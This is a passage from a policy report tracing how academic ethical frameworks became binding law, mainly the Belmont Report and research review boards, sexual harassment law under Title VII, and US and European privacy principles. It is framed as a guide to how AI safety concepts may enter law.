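# How academic ethical frameworks became regulation, and what this implies for AI safety concepts in law

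## How a scholarly idea becomes a binding rule

Many rules that govern science and technology began as scholarly work. Expert committees wrote principles for experiments on people and proposed a time limit on embryo research. Academics developed theories of privacy and tests for fair algorithms. Legislatures, agencies and courts later turned these ideas into binding rules, often in a form their authors had not intended. Since 2023, lawmakers have been doing the same with concepts from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

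A framework is a structured set of principles or tests, worked out by scholars or an expert committee, for judging what is acceptable. A legislature's approval is not enough to make it a rule. In *Regulating Human Research*, the sociologist Sarah Babb distinguishes ethics, which leaves room for reasonable people to disagree about hard cases, from regulations, which require some actions and prohibit others. Somebody has to turn the ethics into regulations, and that work continues long after a law passes. It produces regulatory doctrine, the settled meaning that regulators, courts and regulated bodies give to a rule, including guidance and accepted practice.

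In AI safety, an evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), above which legal duties apply. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of harmful ability, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards should apply to a model.

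### Routes into law

The most direct route is a statute. In a 1936 flood control act, the US Congress required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could go ahead. Legislatures often leave such detail to an agency, whose formal rules are binding, as a statute is. Agencies also publish a great deal that is not binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts agency rules as "secondary hard law" but excludes most supervisory statements and agency expectations because they lack the force of law.

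Courts make law when they decide what a broadly worded statute covers. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination at work but does not mention sexual harassment. Feminist writers argued that harassment was a form of sex discrimination, and in 1986 the Supreme Court agreed. *The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights* (Ryb, 2026) retraces this history.

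Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and become compulsory only when a statute, regulator or contract requires them. Writing standards can also be a way to limit government regulation. The historian Theodore Porter (1996) writes in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that American accountants set up their own standards board so that the Securities and Exchange Commission would not dictate everything to them.

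A government can also make following a rule a condition of funding. US institutions that take federal research funds must have ethics committees to review studies on people. The sociologist John Evans writes in *A Critical History of Bioethics* (2022) that, in practice, essentially all human research in the country goes through such a committee.

The route by which an idea becomes a binding rule helps determine who later checks compliance. Employers learn what Title VII requires mainly from lawsuits. Research institutions seldom face lawsuits over ethics review and instead answer to federal auditors.

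### Soft law and binding law

A court or an agency can enforce binding law. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and commitments that nobody can enforce as such, though they may shape what counts as compliance. Most international agreements on AI are soft law. The exception among those that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys is the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force. But the treaty frames its duties as principles for each country to carry out in domestic law and lets governments choose how to deal with the private sector, so a state could ratify it and leave its AI companies with few new duties.

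Conversely, a voluntary text can acquire legal weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as non-binding. Companies that sign the code can nonetheless follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* is stricter and excludes voluntary codes unless following one creates a formal presumption that the company has met a legal duty already in force. Promises made in anticipation of a future law therefore do not count.

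### Four comparisons

One can trace what happened to a framework by comparing its central claim, the legal text, what regulated organisations do, and whether outcomes change. The harassment case shows why all four are necessary. The claim was that harassment is discrimination and violates a woman's right to equal standing at work, and the Supreme Court accepted it. Employers responded, and by 1997, 75% of American companies had mandatory training for all employees and 95% had grievance procedures for reporting harassment, according to the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev (2020). These figures don't show whether harassment fell, so Dobbin and Kalev looked for a change in outcomes. They reasoned that if the programmes worked, fewer women who were managers or hoped to become managers should leave their jobs because of harassment.

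Evidence of that last kind is scarce, in AI as elsewhere. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. These studies therefore provide much more evidence about what people in companies report doing than about whether those practices help anyone.

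The comparisons yield four verdicts.

| Verdict | Legal text | Regulated organisations | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Keeps the central claim | Do what the claim demands | Show whether the framework was right |
| Reshaped | Puts a different or narrower demand in its place | Follow the new demand, which still constrains them | May change, though perhaps not as the authors hoped |
| Hollowed out | Keeps the framework's words | Carry on much as before, because the central demand no longer constrains anyone | Show little change that the rule could explain |
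| Dropped | Omits the claim, or loses it in a later revision | Have no duty under it | Offer no legal effect to measure |

Different parts of a framework can receive different verdicts, since a legislature may keep one principle and omit another. Calling a framework "hollowed out" requires evidence of how organisations behaved, not just unchanged outcomes. Organisations may obey a rule faithfully and still achieve nothing because the idea behind it was wrong.

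### Why ideas change on the way

Porter argues that people insist on impersonal rules where they do not trust one another's judgement. He says numbers appeal more to officials in a weak position, who have to defend their decisions by pointing to a calculation, than to a secure elite that can exercise discretion.

His main example is the cost-benefit test of 1936. The Corps of Engineers had long worked within a patronage system, in which the congressmen overseeing it wanted projects for their districts and did not examine its figures closely. The new statute by itself caused no abrupt change, and pressure from the Corps' opponents had more effect. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to hearings to question the Corps' sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but they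 made the Corps' discretion hard to defend.

Then a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, claimed the same dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of builder depended on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. The two agencies calculated that balance by different methods and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Conflicts like this one led to uniform methods and to the use of academic economists to apply them.

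If Porter is right, a framework that calls for judgement will enter law as a number, a list or a fixed procedure, most often where the officials in charge face powerful critics. Evans uses the same reasoning to explain why American bioethics settled on a few fixed principles. A regulator who kept wide discretion through years of hostile scrutiny would be evidence against Porter's argument.

Precise rules do not end the struggle either. Porter gives the example of income tax, where accountants find and stretch the loopholes in a detailed code, the authorities add more detail, and the accountants do the same with the new rules.

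Title VII posed the opposite problem because it outlaws discrimination in very general terms and does not say what an employer must do to comply. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman drew on its history to develop the theory of legal endogeneity, according to which the practices of regulated organisations come to define what the law regulating them means. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, sets out the steps in this process.

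Because the law is vague, employers turn to personnel managers, consultants and lawyers, who have reason to exaggerate the legal danger and sell remedies for it. Employers then set up written policies and hearings that look like law, but run them by the norms of management. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers present these structures as proof of good faith. At first, judges occasionally mention a grievance procedure in their decisions. Later they call it relevant, though not enough to clear the employer. Eventually they infer from its existence that the employer did not discriminate. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) describes the same loop, in which professions promote a practice, organisations adopt it, and courts adjust their idea of fairness to include it.

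*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) is the main statistical test. It analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to company structures over the period. They were most likely to defer where plaintiffs lacked clout and where the legal theory required them to rule on things they could not observe, such as motive.

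In harassment law, too, employers adopted grievance procedures before the Supreme Court gave them legal weight. According to Dobbin and Erin Kelly, neither grievance procedures nor training gave employers much legal protection before 1998, and some people warned that a procedure might create liability by making the employer aware of the harassment. Nearly all big employers adopted one anyway. In 1998 the Court held that an employer is presumptively liable for harassment by a supervisor. It also held that if the victim has not suffered a concrete penalty such as dismissal or demotion, the employer can defend itself by pointing to its preventive efforts and the victim's failure to use them.

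Ryb gives the example of Tristana Hunt, who worked nights at a Walmart store in Illinois and reported in 2013 that an assistant manager had been harassing her for months. The store manager interviewed only Hunt and the assistant manager, did not separate them during the eight-day investigation, and found the complaint unsubstantiated because no witness had corroborated it. A federal appeals court ruled for Walmart in 2019, citing the company's policy and its prompt investigation. It also held that Hunt had unreasonably delayed her report, although she had feared retaliation from a man who could fire her. Ryb found at least ten cases in 2024 in which employers won on this defence without a trial.

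This is strong evidence that judges defer, but weaker evidence about what happens in workplaces. Edelman's sample consists of written opinions, so it leaves out disputes that settled. Dobbin notes that corporations settle quickly when a case might set a precedent that favors workers, and fight on when it might set one that favors employers. Part of the increase in deference could therefore come from a change in which disputes reached a judge. Company procedures also sometimes do promote opportunity, but Dobbin complains that they survive because they help employers in court, whether or not they promote opportunity. Some legal scholars also defend the 1998 rule, arguing that no employer can prevent every unwelcome remark and that trying to might mean policing legitimate speech.

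Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity predicts that a vague law comes first, and professionals then spread a practice through an industry in response. Officials approve the practice last, because it exists and not because anyone has shown that it works. A court that demanded proof of results would break this pattern. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics professionals inside companies, already describes AI policy as subject to legal endogeneity.

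In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. Auditors can rarely judge whether a surgeon operates well, but they can check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations and whether its files show that staff followed it. Organisations respond by arranging their work to produce the records that auditors check.

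Financial auditing supports his argument. Porter observes that an auditor's expert opinion on whether a firm is sound would often help shareholders, yet printed accounts generally leave it out. Accountants fear lawsuits if a favourable opinion proves wrong, and regulators prefer standard categories. Accounts can therefore mislead even when they are legal. Babb found a similar attention to procedure in federal audits of research ethics committees.

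If Power is right, money and staff will go into documentation, inspectors will cite missing records more often than harm, and some organisations will pass their audits while failing at what the audits were meant to ensure. If inspectors tested the product themselves, that would be evidence against his view.

All three explanations can hold in a single case, since Porter's mainly concerns how rules are drafted, Edelman's how they are interpreted, and Power's how compliance is inspected. They differ on the effect of precise rules. The process Edelman describes depends on vague law, so a number in a statute should leave companies less room to decide what compliance means, unless the companies also do the measuring.

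### The selection problem

Famous cases overstate how often scholarly ideas become law, because they are mostly cases in which the idea did reach law. Historians and lawyers study the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics, because it shaped the US rules, while a committee report that no legislature took up leaves little to study. The famous cases can still show how ideas tend to change once they become law.

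Nobody seems to have properly counted the academic frameworks that failed to become binding rules. The closest figures are for AI governance in general. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites one inventory of more than 600 soft-law programmes and another of more than 1,400 technical standards, and describes such efforts as far more plentiful than hard laws. These inventories are a poor proxy for academic frameworks, since many of the entries come from companies and standards bodies, and some may yet become binding. But they suggest that most proposals for governing AI have not become law.

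A second bias probably affects the verdicts. Researchers study scandals and lawsuits more than rules that work quietly, which would make hollowing out look more common than it is. One partial remedy is to search the famous cases for the claims that legislators left out, because those at least left a trace in the drafts.

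## Research ethics, 1974 to today: from the Belmont Report to compliance offices

The Belmont Report set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The commission that wrote it kept transcripts of its meetings, so historians can see which ideas the commissioners adopted and which they dropped.

A scandal led Congress to set up the commission. The US Public Health Service had spent forty years watching the course of untreated syphilis in poor black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", as Babb recounts, and did not offer them penicillin when it proved an effective cure. Jean Heller of the Associated Press reported the study in July 1972. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on human experimentation the following year, and President Nixon signed the National Research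 Act in July 1974.

The National Research Act of 1974 created an 11-member National Commission and directed it to identify the "basic ethical principles" for biomedical and behavioural research. It also required institutions that wanted research money from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to have an institutional review board, a committee that reviews studies on people before they start. The department became Health and Human Services (HHS) in 1980.

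### Rules first, principles later

Review boards and the first federal rules are older than the Belmont Report. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges issued at the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential. The Public Health Service had a policy on research subjects from 1966. Many research institutions had local boards by 1974, according to Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf in the Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. In May 1974, two months before the National Research Act, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare turned its grant policies into formal regulations. Alexander Capron, a law professor who had testified at Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings, writes in a comment on Rothstein and Wolf's essay that the department was trying to show Congress that legislation was unnecessary. The commission that the Act created first met that December and submitted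 the Belmont Report in September 1978.

So the principles cannot explain why boards exist or why researchers must ask for consent, but they might still have shaped the revised rules that HHS issued in January 1981. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) draws on oral histories and finds that the people who worked on the report disagree about this. Some commissioners believed that the report had influenced federal regulation. The Commission's consultant Robert Levine, its staff philosopher Tom Beauchamp and its staff director thought that it offered only a general moral framework. The paper agrees with the second group on the basic sections of the 1981 rules.

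Capron, however, describes the 1981 rules as a response to the Commission's recommendations. Both accounts can be right, because the Commission also wrote a separate report on review boards, in which it criticised rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed for its own boards. The FDA withdrew those rules, and in August 1979 the two agencies proposed new, matching ones. The Commission probably influenced the 1981 rules more through this practical report than through its statement of principles.

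The federal rules took three of their most important terms, "generalizable knowledge", "human subject" and "IRB", from the Belmont Report, according to Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*. Beauchamp helped draft the report, so he is not a neutral source, but the article relies largely on the Commission's transcripts and drafts.

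Federal rules still use "generalizable knowledge" as the test for what a board must review. At Kennedy's hearings, the physician Jay Katz had warned that doctors were increasingly calling their experiments therapy because the guidelines did not cover therapy. Congress therefore asked the Commission to say where research ends and medical practice begins. Levine at first thought nobody could separate the two cleanly, but the commissioners eventually distinguished them by purpose. A doctor who tries something solely to help a patient is practising medicine, while an activity designed to produce knowledge that holds beyond the individual case is research and needs a board's review. Beauchamp and Saghai point out that the commissioners hardly debated what "generalizable" meant and that neither regulators nor bioethicists have analysed it carefully since.

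The commissioners also worried about medical practice. Many common treatments had never been properly tested, and Toulmin, another of the staff philosophers, suspected that some were riskier than well-designed research. But Congress had not given the Commission authority over practice. Robert Cooke, one of the commissioners, told his colleagues that if the bill had done so, organised medicine would have made such a fuss that the Commission "never would have been born". Early drafts gave hospital committees and professional societies a duty to appraise doubtful techniques, but the final report omitted that passage. Under the verdicts used here, this claim counts as dropped by the scholars themselves, because they knew what doctors and Congress would accept.

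The principles had a clearer effect on gene therapy. In 1977 the Commission applied them in a report on research with children, and recommended national public review of studies that a local board could not properly judge. HHS included such a review in its 1983 rules on research with children. A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) took on this review for gene therapy and drew up seven questions for anyone proposing a trial, covering the disease, the alternatives, the expected harms, the expected benefits, fair selection of patients, consent and privacy. NIH approved the first trial in 1990, for patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. Nagai and colleagues see the three principles clearly in these questions. The principles may have had more effect here than on the 1981 rules because gene therapy had no established procedure for them to displace.

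### From three principles to three procedures

The Commission began with a longer list of principles. At a conference in February 1976, the theologian Karen Lebacqz proposed seven, including concern for harm to people outside the study and compensatory justice, which means making amends to those who have suffered a wrong. Toulmin added protection of the weak and powerless. Joseph Brady, a psychologist, then reduced the list to beneficence, freedom and justice. Freedom became respect for persons, which the staff philosophers wanted to mean respect for autonomy. Many commissioners would not accept this, and in the final report the principle also includes a duty to protect people who cannot decide for themselves.

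The Belmont Report pairs each principle with a practice: respect for persons with informed consent, beneficence with an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice with fair selection of subjects. Each practice makes its principle easier to check but doesn't cover everything the principle means.

Consent is the easiest of the three to put in writing. When Babb joined her university's board in 2009, she received a list of eight standard elements of consent. Researchers could get a waiver for one or more elements, or for the duty to document consent, and the two kinds of waiver had different conditions. A board can check all this without finding out whether participants understood what they were agreeing to.

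Beneficence covers benefits to society as well as to subjects, but the Belmont Report did not develop the social side, as the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) notes. Federal rules then narrowed the principle further by forbidding review boards, when they judge risk, to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. Rothstein and Wolf cite a study of 22 countries in which only the United States forbade its boards to consider the implications for society.

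The Belmont Report treats justice mainly as a question of who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. Compensatory justice was not kept as a separate principle. A review board can ask why a researcher wants to recruit prisoners or the patients of one public hospital. But because it reviews one study at a time, it has little means of judging whether research as a whole treats a group fairly.

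The procedures spread slowly. The 1981 rules applied to HHS, while 22 other federal agencies had their own. In December 1981 a successor commission recommended that all of them adopt a common core. It thought 180 days would be enough, but the process took nearly ten years. In June 1991, 14 other departments and agencies joined HHS in adopting what became known as the Common Rule (Federal Register, 2011). AmeriCorps, the national service agency, finalised its adoption only in October 2024 (*Protection of Human Subjects*, 2024). The rule still binds only research that the federal government conducts or funds, although many universities apply it to all their research.

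### Why officials prefer a few fixed principles

Beauchamp and the philosopher James Childress published a similar scheme in 1979, with four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Critics coined the name principlism for this way of reasoning, in which people weigh a few general principles against one another rather than derive an answer from a single theory. It came to dominate hospital ethics as well as research ethics, and writers on AI ethics later borrowed it.

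Evans attributes its success to the needs of a bureaucratic state. American officials are unelected, and the public does not trust them to use their own moral judgement. Evans asks readers to imagine the outcry if the NIH director announced a policy based on personal moral beliefs. An official who applies principles that all citizens supposedly share appears to use no discretion. A short list of principles also makes a messy moral argument look like a calculation and lets outsiders see which considerations went into it. The principles fit liberal law, which lets people pursue their own good until they harm others. Doctors and scientists could accept the principles too, since medicine already taught them to do good and avoid harm.

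Evans argues that this success ended an older debate about what biomedical technology was for. In the 1960s, scientists and theologians had debated whether its goal should be to perfect humanity, to obey God or to end inequality. Once officials had a fixed set of ends, the only question left was whether a given experiment satisfied them. Theologians wanted to discuss the ends themselves, so they lost interest and left the debate.

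Evans uses the example of a trial of cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of sound. A scholar of disability might object that the trial will teach society to value bodily diversity less. A review board can consider that objection only if someone restates it as a harm to an individual participant, and in that form it is weak.

The argument explains principlism's persistence better than its origins. Congress asked for principles in the Act, and the department was already running a system of boards and rules before it had any principles. American distrust of officials cannot be the whole explanation either, since Evans finds principlism dominant in Britain too. The principles also did not make decisions calculable, because the Belmont Report neither ranks them nor gives a method for resolving conflicts between them. The rule left those judgements to local boards and fixed the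 surrounding procedure in detail, so Porter's expectation that officials under suspicion will replace judgement with rules is only half right here.

### Babb's study of compliance offices

Babb studied what institutions did with this procedure. She interviewed more than fifty people, mostly current or former review board administrators, along with former regulators, consultants and faculty members. She also used a wide range of other sources. Her interviews are strong evidence of how the offices work but weaker evidence of what research participants experience, because most of the interviewees run or used to run those offices.

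Until the late 1990s, she found, a typical board consisted of faculty volunteers under an unpaid chair, with one clerical assistant. Board members took ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. Then a new round of research scandals led federal regulators to discipline several prominent institutions for non-compliance, without fully defining what the rules required. Universities and medical centres responded by adopting the most conservative reading of the rules and hiring skilled staff to apply it.

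By 2007 more than half the respondents in a survey of the field worked in offices with at least three full-time staff, and some offices had nine or more. A survey published the same year put the median annual cost of a board at an academic medical centre at $781,224, most of it salaries. Many biomedical studies went to commercial boards instead. In 2018 the largest of these charged $1,864 per study and another $1,076 for each principal investigator.

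Babb calls the result a compliance bureaucracy, a non-government office whose skilled staff interpret, apply and document government rules. Faculty members are still the majority on boards and debate the riskiest studies. The staff, who approved Babb's own study by themselves, decide whether a study is exempt, write consent form templates and tell researchers what to change before a board sees their plans.

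The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which supervises this system for HHS, had 22 employees when Babb visited and was responsible for more than 10,000 boards in the United States and abroad. It usually audited an institution only after learning of a problem, and it had no power to set formal precedents on ethical questions. Its auditors therefore mainly checked whether a properly constituted board had considered the required criteria and followed its own policies. An institution had to prove this for every decision, which it could do only with written records. Audits were rare, but an institution that could not produce its records might be in serious trouble, so it made sense to document everything.

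This is close to what Power would expect, but Babb disagrees with the sociologists, including Edelman, who studied equal opportunity offices and saw them largely as a way for companies to display their commitment to the law. Babb objects that faculty boards had already served this symbolic function for decades, at little cost. Institutions that needed only a symbol had no reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year replacing the volunteers. She concludes that they were paying for technical work. Full-time staff can master complicated rules, produce reliable records in large numbers and get studies through review faster.

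Her comparison with other fields supports this. Research ethics and financial regulation offices both face inspections, and both started using compliance software and outside vendors to cut costs. Equal opportunity offices, which courts judge by recognisable gestures of good faith, did not.

The argument shows that the offices do real work, but not that this work protects participants. An office can be very good at producing records that have little to do with anyone's safety. Edelman's broader theory also still holds, though in an unexpected way. Like the employers Edelman studied, universities redefined what the law meant in practice. But the employers had turned vague law to their own advantage, while universities made it stricter because they feared losing federal funds.

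### Do review boards protect anyone?

The stricter reading affected social scientists most. In 1979 the department had proposed to exempt surveys and similar studies with almost no risk, so that boards could concentrate on biomedical research. Babb found that local offices later brought exempt and unfunded projects under review anyway, though no new rule required it. The National Academies describe the dispute over how the rules should apply to social and behavioural research as decades old and unresolved. Research on improving health care had similar problems. According to *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, unclear guidelines and fear of liability could lead boards to impose standards that conflict with the spirit of the Belmont Report.

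Boards also treat identical studies differently. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one low-risk project on improving care through 14 boards. Twelve gave it an expedited review, and two sent it to a full meeting. Eleven sites had to obtain documented consent, and three did not. Local investigators spent an average of 45 days preparing their submissions, and the boards then took an average of 14 days to approve the project. This is a single study, and local conditions might justify some variation, but it is harder to see how they could justify asking patients for documented consent in one hospital and not in another for the same project.

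The best evidence on what boards discuss comes from Charles Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a critical account of the system, summarises the results. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. In 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, the panels did not address ways to reduce the risk. When a study excluded groups without an explicit justification, the panels did not raise the issue in 60% of cases.

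Members may have weighed some of these points privately before the meeting, so the figures could overstate the neglect. Still, boards give the most attention to consent, which has the most paperwork. They give less to risks and benefits, and little to fair selection. Respect for persons has become a documentation requirement that still binds researchers. Justice comes closest to losing its practical effect, at least in ordinary reviews, although the separate rules for research on children and prisoners remain in force.

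None of this shows whether boards reduce harm, and hardly anyone has tried to measure it. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* notes that the country has no national mechanism for gathering systematic evidence about boards. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that the quality of even a single decision is hard to assess, because the Belmont principles cannot settle every case beyond dispute. A voluntary accreditation body requires institutions to assess the quality of their reviews, but Rothstein and Wolf find that it offers no clear criteria for doing so.

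Defenders of review boards rely mainly on history. White (2020), in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, argues from the abuses that preceded the rules. No reading of the Belmont principles could justify the Tuskegee study, as Babb observes, and a board that applied them would have to reject it. Much of a board's benefit may also be invisible, because researchers do not propose studies they know it will refuse. This is plausible, but medical training, journalism and public attitudes have also changed since 1972, and nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the boards.

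A recent case supports both sides. In 2021 the federal office learned that a participant in a study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Puresource News, a news aggregator, reports that investigators found failures in the ethics board's review of proposed research, and that the office halted all HHS-funded clinical research at the institute until October 2024. The local board had not worked properly, but the office then forced the institute to restructure its system of protection, which an institution left to itself might not have done.

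### Revising the rule without evidence

HHS began the first revision of the Common Rule in 2011 and finished it in 2017. The department proposed requiring consent for research on blood and tissue samples even when they carried no names, and extending the rule to clinical trials without federal funding. The final text, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), contains neither change. Capron thinks the long delay was partly to blame, because HHS had bundled so many overdue changes together that somebody objected to almost every one.

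The changes that survived include a summary of "key information" in consent forms, a single review board for most studies with several sites, and a new definition of research that leaves out oral history. Molly Klote, who directed the federal office in 2025, said that many of the changes came from expert opinion and that nobody had gathered data "to see if they are really working" (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*).

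Klote wanted to deregulate, and planned to find out first which requirements were useful. Federal agencies can waive parts of the rule, so she proposed randomised trials in which some institutions would work without a given requirement. The Department of Veterans Affairs had agreed to fund a coordinator for five years. An NIH official had also promised money for routine audits, which would have included institutions with no complaints against them. The official retired, and HHS dismissed Klote in July 2025, after six months in the job, while the agreement on the coordinator was still unsigned.

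HHS had apparently already disbanded the expert committee that advised it on research protections, according to the lawyers Bourque and Hesse (2025). Puresource News reports that the federal office has since shrunk to 10 employees, while advisers recommended 42 in 2000. The site gives the wrong year for the committee's end, so its figures deserve some caution, but Defino also describes senior departures and stalled work. Steinbrook (2025), of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thinks federal oversight of research ethics is under serious threat. An HHS spokeswoman says the office can still do its job.

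Most of the system's staff work for universities, hospitals and commercial boards, and these cuts do not affect them. Babb had suggested that this might be an advantage of the American arrangement, since private offices can keep protecting people when politicians turn against regulation. But these offices were built to satisfy federal auditors, and it is unclear how much institutions will spend on them if audits become even rarer.

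HHS is considering a revision of the rule that would expand exemptions and reduce the burden on investigators and boards, according to its regulatory agenda. The department also wants to clarify "undue influence", which covers improper pressure short of a threat, as when doctors recruit their own patients, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical commentary that quotes the agenda. As of early October, HHS had not published the wording of the new exemptions (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew). The department acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. Without trials like those Klote planned, it will have to choose the exemptions largely on expert opinion, as it did in 2017.

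## Privacy principles, 1973 to 2018: one idea adopted and thinned, another renamed

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which ran the review system for research on people, also commissioned the report from which most privacy law descends. HEW set up an advisory committee on computerised records in 1972, and the committee's July 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice.

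The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reproduces the Code's five principles in *The Code of Fair Information Practices*. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it. They must be able to correct the record. They must also be able to stop an organisation that obtained information for one purpose from using it for another without their consent. Organisations must make sure that data are reliable enough for the intended use and take precautions against misuse. The committee wanted a law applying these principles to all automated personal data systems, in companies as well as in government.

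Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists the committee's report among the more significant influences on it. But the Act binds only federal agencies. It also lets an agency disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record, and agencies write their own lists of routine uses. According to *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the Senate bill would have created a Privacy Commission to examine plans for new federal data banks and report harmful ones to Congress. The final Act created only a temporary study commission.

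The principles fared better abroad. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, issued guidelines that expanded them. Purpose specification requires an organisation to state its purposes no later than when it collects the data. Use limitation restricts the organisation to those purposes, or compatible ones, unless the person consents or the law authorises something else. The guidelines also limit how much data an organisation may collect. They are soft law, but the EU made similar principles binding in a 1995 directive and again in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

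### How notice and consent took over in the United States

American companies faced no such general law. Cameron Kerry, a lawyer who led the Obama administration's task force on consumer privacy, writes in *Why protecting privacy is a losing game today* (2018) that officials in the 1990s wanted the internet to grow without regulation. They borrowed the model of informed consent from medicine and research on people. Websites would tell users what data they collected, and users would choose accordingly.

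The government did not formally abandon the older principles. The Information Infrastructure Task Force (1995), a federal body, published revised ones, arguing that the Code dated from an era of paper records. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, listed its core principles in a 1998 report to Congress as notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. The list had no separate limit on a company's purposes in handling data or on how much it could collect.

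Outside a few sectors such as health and credit, a company's main legal duty was to keep the promises in its privacy policy. The FTC relied mainly on its power to punish deception, which a company could avoid by disclosing in general terms that it might do almost anything with people's data.

Kerry thinks consent was perhaps practical in the 1990s but is now "a fantasy". When the GDPR took effect, the journalist Joanna Stern printed the privacy policies companies had sent her, and the paper stretched farther than a football field. Street cameras and other people's smart speakers collect data about people who were never asked for consent. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that clearer policies would not solve the problem, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when agreeing.

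Europe kept more of the original idea. The GDPR applies to all personal data, requires a legitimate purpose, and limits companies to the data they need for it. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using data. Another is the company's "legitimate interest", unless the person's own interests outweigh it. Kerry finds the GDPR too prescriptive for the United States to copy, but he acknowledges that it forced companies to look closely at what they collect and why. In this report's terms, European lawmakers adopted the fair information practices, while American commercial practice reshaped them into a duty for companies to give notice and keep their promises. That duty constrains companies, but much less than the Code was meant to.

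The principles themselves made this easier. The law professor Fred Cate pointed out that purpose specification does not restrict which purposes a company may choose. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, adds that most of the other principles depend on this choice, because the purpose determines how much data a company needs, what else it may do with them and how well it must protect them. European regulators had the same problem and tried to set standards for acceptable purposes, while American officials mostly left the choice to companies.

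### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum had proposed an alternative, contextual integrity, which *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) introduced to legal scholars. The theory treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy or control. Medicine, education, friendship and politics each have norms about who may tell what to whom. A flow respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting and is suspect if it breaks them. Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different spheres of life distribute goods by different rules.

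The 2004 article describes two kinds of norm, one about what information is appropriate to reveal and one about how it may spread. Later versions of the theory describe every flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which it passes).

Nissenbaum's example is a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender and the bank is the recipient. The information is a credit report, and the transmission principle is the applicant's consent, given in a signed waiver. If the bureau sent the same report to the applicant's neighbour, only the recipient would differ, but the flow would break the norm. Other transmission principles include confidentiality, sale, reciprocity and legal compulsion. In Nissenbaum's view, defining privacy as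 control over information wrongly treats one transmission principle as the whole of privacy.

New technology often breaks old norms, sometimes for the better, so the theory also needs a way to judge new flows. It compares the old and new flows first by their benefits and harms to the people affected, then by general values such as fairness and freedom, and finally by how well they serve the purposes of the social setting. The final comparison sets the theory apart. If patients avoid diagnosis because too many people can see their records, this harms them and undermines the aim of preventing disease. A secret ballot protects each voter from intimidation and also protects democracy, which depends on people voting as they wish.

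### "Respect for Context"

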